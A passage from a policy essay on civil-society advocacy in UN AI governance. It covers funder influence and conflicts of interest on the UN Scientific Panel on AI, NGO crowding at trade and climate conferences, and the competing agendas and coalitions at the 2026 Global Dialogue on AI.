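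A clearer warning sign appeared at Epoch AI, the research group whose computing data seems to have reached the Panel's report. In 2024 OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics that Epoch AI developed. The contract kept Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's involvement until about the time OpenAI announced its own results on the test, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not know who was paying. A funder thus controlled what a non-profit could tell the public, although this does not show that Epoch AI changed its findings.

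Funders can also shape a debate without changing any organisation's views. If wealthy donors mostly support research on loss of control, governments will hear from more experts on that subject, even if each expert is sincere. The groups still represent the views they claim to hold, so this isn't capture. Disclosure by individual groups would not reveal the effect, so someone would have to add up the grants across the field to see it.

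### Can safety rules do without the companies?

The main objection to an Article 5.3 for AI is that companies have information that safety rules depend on. They know how they trained a model, how it behaved in internal tests and which incidents never became public. A panel that refused to deal with them would have to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

Tobacco regulators avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to hand over information without giving them a role in policy. The guidelines apply this requirement to market share, revenue and lobbying (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026). Governments could do the same with AI test results and incident reports, and the EU already does so in part. But the UN Panel cannot compel anyone to answer, so it would need governments to share what they collect or companies to cooperate voluntarily.

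The moral case for excluding AI developers is also weaker than it was for tobacco companies. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and health ministries want people to stop buying them. Most governments want more AI, and developers have some interest in preventing accidents. Developers' interests conflict with the public's on narrower questions, such as how much testing a release needs or who pays for the damage it causes.

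Even excluding every company employee would leave academics whose research depends on company money. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from an Irish civil liberties group, makes this argument about the expert panel that advises on the EU AI Act. ICCL concludes that the European Commission should keep industry-linked experts off that panel, partly because companies could challenge its decisions in court if it were not impartial. The UN Panel only summarises research, so it faces less legal risk, and it could choose from a wider range of safeguards:

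| Option | What it would achieve | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published declarations | Outsiders see each member's employer, investments and grants | Reveals a conflict without limiting its effect |
| Recusal | Members do not draft or decide on passages about their employer | Some findings affect every AI company |
| Separate channel | Companies submit evidence without helping to write the conclusions | Companies choose what to submit |
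| Cap on industry-linked members | No bloc of company staff can dominate | Someone has to decide which ties count |
| Full exclusion | Removes the most obvious conflicts | Loses expertise and leaves conflicts with governments |

According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency already publishes individual declarations of interest in a searchable database, while a committee at the UN's climate science panel reviews them confidentially. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) have already proposed a separate channel for companies. Their *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested separate councils for industry and civil society, and a cap on experts with industry ties. In a version of the proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the industry council would pass information about risks to the scientists.

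Published declarations of interest, recusal and a separate channel for company evidence would work best together. A Google DeepMind researcher could explain how companies test models, and the Panel could take DeepMind's data as labelled evidence, but other members would write any finding on whether DeepMind's tests were adequate. Readers could then see which findings depend on developers' figures. The companies would still have an advantage in information, because the Panel already relies heavily on those figures.

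The Panel writes its own procedures, so it could adopt all three without a new resolution. NGOs that ask it to will be more convincing if they publish their own donors, amounts and grant conditions. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue could also ask every speaker from outside government to say who paid for their trip, as the climate talks now do.

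## What happens when hundreds of groups compete for attention?

As more organisations approach the same officials, each gets less of their attention, and so does each issue as more demands enter a negotiation. Researchers studying trade and climate conferences have found that many groups attend once and never return, but have not shown how much crowding reduces a group's influence. Crowding probably hurts well-known organisations least. These organisations also help decide which new concerns other groups take up, and the main digital rights coalitions have not yet taken up loss of control of AI.

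### How dilution works

Dilution, the loss of attention caused by crowding, can affect organisations or issues. If a delegate has time for ten meetings and fifty groups ask for one, forty won't get one, even if all fifty want the same thing. If governments will agree on only five priorities, a sixth issue has to displace one of them, even if only six groups are asking.

Suppose that 500 organisations each send a submission to a UN consultation, and that officials pick 25 at random to read. Each submission has a 5% chance of being read. If 20 organisations make the same request, officials have about a 64% chance of reading that request at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

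On average, officials read one of the 20 groups' submissions, whether the groups make the same request or 20 different ones. Agreement makes officials more likely to see the request the groups care about most, but less likely to see their other requests. If all 500 organisations formed blocs of 20, officials would see about 16 different requests on average instead of up to 25. Replacing 20 submissions with a single joint paper would be a mistake under these rules, because the paper would have the same 5% chance of being read as any other submission.

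Officials are more likely to read submissions from organisations they know. Suppose 500 organisations each send one submission, and officials know 40 of them. They read 20 submissions from those 40 and five from the other 460. A known organisation then has a 50% chance of being read, and an unknown one has about 1%. If 20 unknown organisations make the same request, the chance that officials read it is still only about 20%. About 60 would have to make it to match one known organisation. An unknown group would therefore do better to persuade one known organisation to adopt its request than to recruit 50 others like itself.

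These numbers are invented. Real officials may also take repetition as a sign of wide support, or dismiss it if the wording is identical. They can now have an AI system summarise every submission, which would help groups whose submissions nobody would otherwise read. But a two-page summary of 500 submissions has to leave most of them out, and would probably favour requests that many groups make.

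Relying on a well-known organisation also has a drawback. *Non-governmental organisations and the regulation of harmful commodity industries* applies political scientists Stroup and Wong's idea of the "authority trap". Most NGOs remain obscure, and the few that become prominent have to protect their status. Interviews with advocates working on alcohol and ultra-processed food suggested that leading organisations were reluctant to condemn governments they regularly deal with, and preferred modest "vanilla victories" to radical change. If a small group gets such an organisation to take up its demand, the organisation may soften the demand before it reaches delegates.

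### What happened at trade and climate conferences

Some political scientists study advocacy groups the way ecologists study animal populations. They ask how many groups are active in an area, how varied they are, and how many enter or leave. In a 2019 article, Lisa Dellmuth and Elizabeth Bloodgood proposed studying these populations together with the groups' strategies and political opportunities, because a tactic that works for one group may fail when hundreds use it.

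*Open the door to more of the same?* (Hanegraaff, Beyers and Braun, 2011) traced 1,992 organisations that attended, or had permission to attend, the seven ministerial conferences of the World Trade Organization (WTO) between 1996 and 2009. Attendance rose from 108 organisations in 1996 to 812 in 2005, then fell to 395 in 2009. It also dipped in 2001, when the conference was held in Doha two months after the September 11 attacks, with few hotel rooms and strict visa rules.

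The growing number of groups mostly did not bring the wider range of interests that supporters of openness had expected. Agricultural organisations rose from 11% of the economic groups in 1996 to 42% in 2009, so many of the newcomers represented an interest that already had plenty of advocates. Business groups and NGOs had similar shares throughout, so business did not crowd out NGOs. The main exception was geography, as organisations from developed countries fell from 81% of the total at the Seattle conference in 1999 to 53% ten years later.

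Very few organisations came to every conference. Seattle attracted many newcomers, and most of them were absent from each later meeting. Doha attracted far fewer, but a majority came to the next two. The published return rates imply more participants at some conferences than Hanegraaff and colleagues counted, so this pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. They suggest that conferences that are harder to reach may select for experienced groups with more resources. If so, making a meeting easier to attend will bring in many groups that are unlikely to keep coming long enough to build relationships with delegates.

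*Should I stay or should I go?*, a 2020 article, tested the effect of crowding using data on 5,627 non-state participants at UN climate conferences. It found that the more of them mobilise, the less likely each one is to keep coming. Many attended only once.

A group that leaves a conference hasn't necessarily failed. It may have come for one agenda item or to meet its allies. By 2009 the WTO's main negotiations had also stalled, which gave everyone less reason to attend. Neither study measured whether the groups that stayed had more influence, and Hanegraaff and colleagues warn that an unbalanced crowd does not prove that the resulting policy favours the majority.

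The best evidence that crowding makes it harder to reach policymakers comes from outside the UN. *Standing in a crowded room* (2020) found that individual groups had less access in policy areas with more groups, although their own characteristics still mattered a great deal. A UN meeting differs from national politics because almost 200 governments attend, so a group that cannot reach the German delegation can try the Kenyan one.

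Crowding also seems to change what groups do. Bush and Hadden (2019), in *Density and Decline in the Founding of International NGOs*, studied American organisations that work internationally and concluded that a crowded field discourages people from founding new ones. Their later book, *Crowded Out* (2025), adds that organisations have become more specialised and have spread out geographically, even though many problems are complex and some places need concentrated help. Specialising makes sense for an organisation that needs to stand out to donors, but it may suit delegates less if they have to hear from several specialists to understand one problem.

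Competition can make groups more cautious or more confrontational. Bush found that organisations promoting democracy abroad became more technical and less confrontational as they competed, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni expects a newcomer to turn radical when moderates already dominate. Both could be right if the organisations Bush studied depended on funders who disliked confrontation and the radical newcomers did not.

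The COP28 climate conference in Dubai had more than 80,000 participants in 2023, about a third of them from outside government, according to IÉSEG's *Climate Policy*. It describes research arguing that this growth in attendance undermines the quality of their participation. The size and complexity of the climate conferences had also obscured participants' agendas and their ties to one another, so Xie, Escher and colleagues analysed two decades of side events by machine in *Tracing inclusivity at UNFCCC conferences through side events and interest group dynamics*. The Global Dialogue on AI has met only once, so nobody can yet calculate how many of its participants will return. The participant list for May 2027 will give the first indication.

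### Who decides which issues a network adopts

Many concerns never reach delegates because other NGOs do not take them up. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter contrasts landmines and blinding lasers, which states had restricted or banned after successful campaigns, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which campaigners were largely ignoring. She argues that the most connected organisations in a network act as gatekeepers. Other groups look to them to learn which issues are serious, so a concern they decline may never gain wider support.

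Autonomous weapons soon provided a test. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter recounts that a few academics had been calling for a ban since 2004 but the advocacy community had virtually ignored them. Within a month of Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and 30 NGOs came to its London conference the following April. The weapons had not become more dangerous that winter, which supports her argument that Human Rights Watch's endorsement mattered.

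The dates make the case look more conclusive than it is. Some of the nine had probably agreed to join before the report appeared, and American drone strikes had already made robotic warfare a familiar subject. Staff with experience of earlier treaty campaigns may have mattered as much as their employers.

Gatekeepers' choices also follow a pattern. In focus groups for *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), people who worked on human security most often explained their choices by features of the issue and relations within the network. A concern is easier to adopt if its victims are visible and it does not intrude on another organisation's area of work.

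Loss of control of AI is at a disadvantage in this competition because it has few identifiable victims so far and the groups that work on it mostly have their own network, which includes the Future of Life Institute and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The five coalitions that reported jointly on the 2026 Dialogue come mainly from digital rights and digital justice, and they left loss of control off their list of prohibitions. Carpenter's research suggests that persuading one of the organisations at the centre of these coalitions to take up the issue could bring in many others.

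Safety groups depend less on such gatekeepers than early campaigners against autonomous weapons did. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, and 20 national leaders called for testing of frontier models without waiting for the digital rights coalitions. But those coalitions supply many of the civil society voices at the Dialogue, particularly those from developing countries. If they never mention loss of control, delegates may conclude that only rich countries and a few specialists worry about it.

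Groups worried about superintelligence can probably win a coalition's support most easily by proposing something it already wants. A rights group that asks companies to answer for the harm their systems cause can agree that operators must be able to switch a system off without accepting any forecast about superintelligence. The risk is that "human oversight" then comes to mean a person reviewing welfare decisions, and the text no longer addresses the original concern.

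### Five agendas at the 2026 Dialogue

The groups in the 2026 Dialogue disagreed more about what to fix first in AI governance than about what is wrong with it. Their statements fall into roughly five agendas.

**Development and digital justice** groups start with who owns the technology. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), written with the Global South Alliance, argues that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply minerals, land, water and cheap labour. The groups asked the Dialogue to end "AI extractivism", hold companies accountable, share data more fairly, invest in public computing power, and give richer countries greater responsibilities.

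**Gender** is a recurring theme in APC's own work. *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026) describes what APC did in Geneva that week, both at the Dialogue and at a parallel UN forum. An APC manager said that gender must be part of all digital governance and "not treated as a standalone issue". A coalition that includes APC presented feminist principles for governing AI.

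The other three agendas are **human rights**, **child safety** and **catastrophic risk**.

| Agenda | Where it meets the others | Where it competes |
|---|---|---|
| Development and digital justice | Corporate accountability; sharing the capacity to test systems | Wants money for computing power, which others may want for testing |
| Gender | Incident reports that record who was harmed | Can shrink to a phrase in a preamble when governments cut a text |
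| Human rights | Red lines; independent assessment | Puts surveillance and discrimination ahead of harms that have not happened yet |
| Child safety | Testing before release; incident reporting | Age checks and scanning of messages can threaten privacy |
| Catastrophic risk | Testing, incident reporting and liability | Limits on powerful open models can restrict access |

Some of these conflicts are smaller than they seem. Public computing power used for crop forecasts or small models in local languages would fall far below any threshold at which safety groups want regulation to start. A testing rule that covered only the most capable models would currently apply mostly to American and Chinese companies, which is close to what the digital justice groups mean by differentiated responsibilities. The conflict would become real if a public facility trained a frontier model, or if a developing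 country wanted to release a dangerous model openly.

Incident reporting could serve all five agendas. A single form could record whether a child was affected, whether women or a minority suffered most, in which country the harm occurred, and whether the system had resisted an instruction to stop. Each group would learn something from the answers. But every extra question gives some government or company a reason to object, so groups that support the form could still compete for space on it.

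Sympathetic governments cannot always resolve this competition, because their own speaking time is limited too. If a small delegation raises incident reporting, gender and public computing power in one three-minute speech, listeners will probably remember none of the three.

### Joint statements, constituencies and a division of labour

A joint statement puts the names of well-known organisations on a request from lesser-known ones. In the invented example, that could raise an unknown group's chance from about 1% to 50%. The survey of NGOs described earlier gives some reason for caution, since ties with other non-profits had a clear effect on self-rated influence in regional organisations but not at the UN.

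Agreeing on a joint request also takes time, and often makes the request vaguer or longer. The red lines campaign gained wide support partly by not endorsing a particular list. The five coalitions' report contained so many requests that the co-chairs could satisfy several without addressing the hardest ones. An organisation with full-time policy staff usually writes the first draft, often in English, and a group with two employees gets a few days to comment. Humanity Journal's *Beyond Good Intentions* discusses a book whose contributors complain that much international advocacy is led from the North and under-represents the people affected. The digital justice groups avoided this by writing their own statement, but it then had to compete with the others.

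Observer organisations at the UN climate talks sort themselves into nine constituencies, including business, environmental organisations, trade unions, Indigenous Peoples, women and youth. Each constituency has contact people who deal with the secretariat and arrange who speaks when the chair gives observers the floor. A youth group therefore competes with other youth groups for a speaking slot, not with an oil company's association. A similar system in the AI Dialogue would provide the distinction the Global South Alliance asked for between civil society and other "non-state stakeholders".

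Constituencies divide speaking time among groups, but they do not make delegates listen, and they have not stopped the climate conferences from becoming overcrowded. The rivalries they were meant to manage can also persist within them. The Climate Action Network and a climate justice coalition still divide the environmental constituency's speaking time, years after the movement split at Copenhagen.

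The categories would matter a great deal for AI. Catastrophic risk groups might have to share a slot with university researchers or human rights organisations, and a Kenyan group that represents women who label training data could belong under gender, labour or development. Categories are hard to change once the UN has chosen them. Walker and Groen (2025), in *Access and meaningful participation of non-state actors in the UNFCCC process*, use the term "path-dependencies" to describe how past choices constrain the climate talks. Contact people also need time and travel money, which favours large Northern organisations unless the rules reserve places for others and someone pays their costs.

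Groups can also divide the work. The Global Network Initiative and a research centre in Delhi run a project called MAP-AI, which is preparing proposals for the May 2027 Dialogue. Tewari (2026), in *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications*, describes its three working groups:

- **Safe and trusted AI** covers evaluations, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and may propose definitions of unacceptable risk.
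- **Global AI governance** covers red lines, liability and corporate accountability.
- **Context-driven infrastructure** covers regional capacity, shared computing resources, open and small-scale AI, and environmental effects.

All three working groups cover human rights, gender and child rights, so no organisation has to defend those subjects alone. Each working group has one leader from an organisation based in the South and one from the North. Members can come from governments and companies as well as civil society, which may help them find a state willing to present a proposal. Joining also gives safety groups a practical way to meet the organisations that Carpenter would call gatekeepers.

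The arrangement has weak points. Separating safety from red lines may be convenient for the organisers but fit the subject poorly, since a ban on dangerous systems can't be enforced without a test for danger. A small organisation also has to choose one working group and trust others with the rest of its agenda. The work is voluntary, with monthly online meetings from October 2026 to June 2027. Meeting online saves on travel, but an employee of a large think tank attends during paid hours, while a volunteer in Lagos or La Paz may have to give up an evening. A modest payment for participants without salaried policy staff would help Southern groups more than another invitation to sign a finished text.
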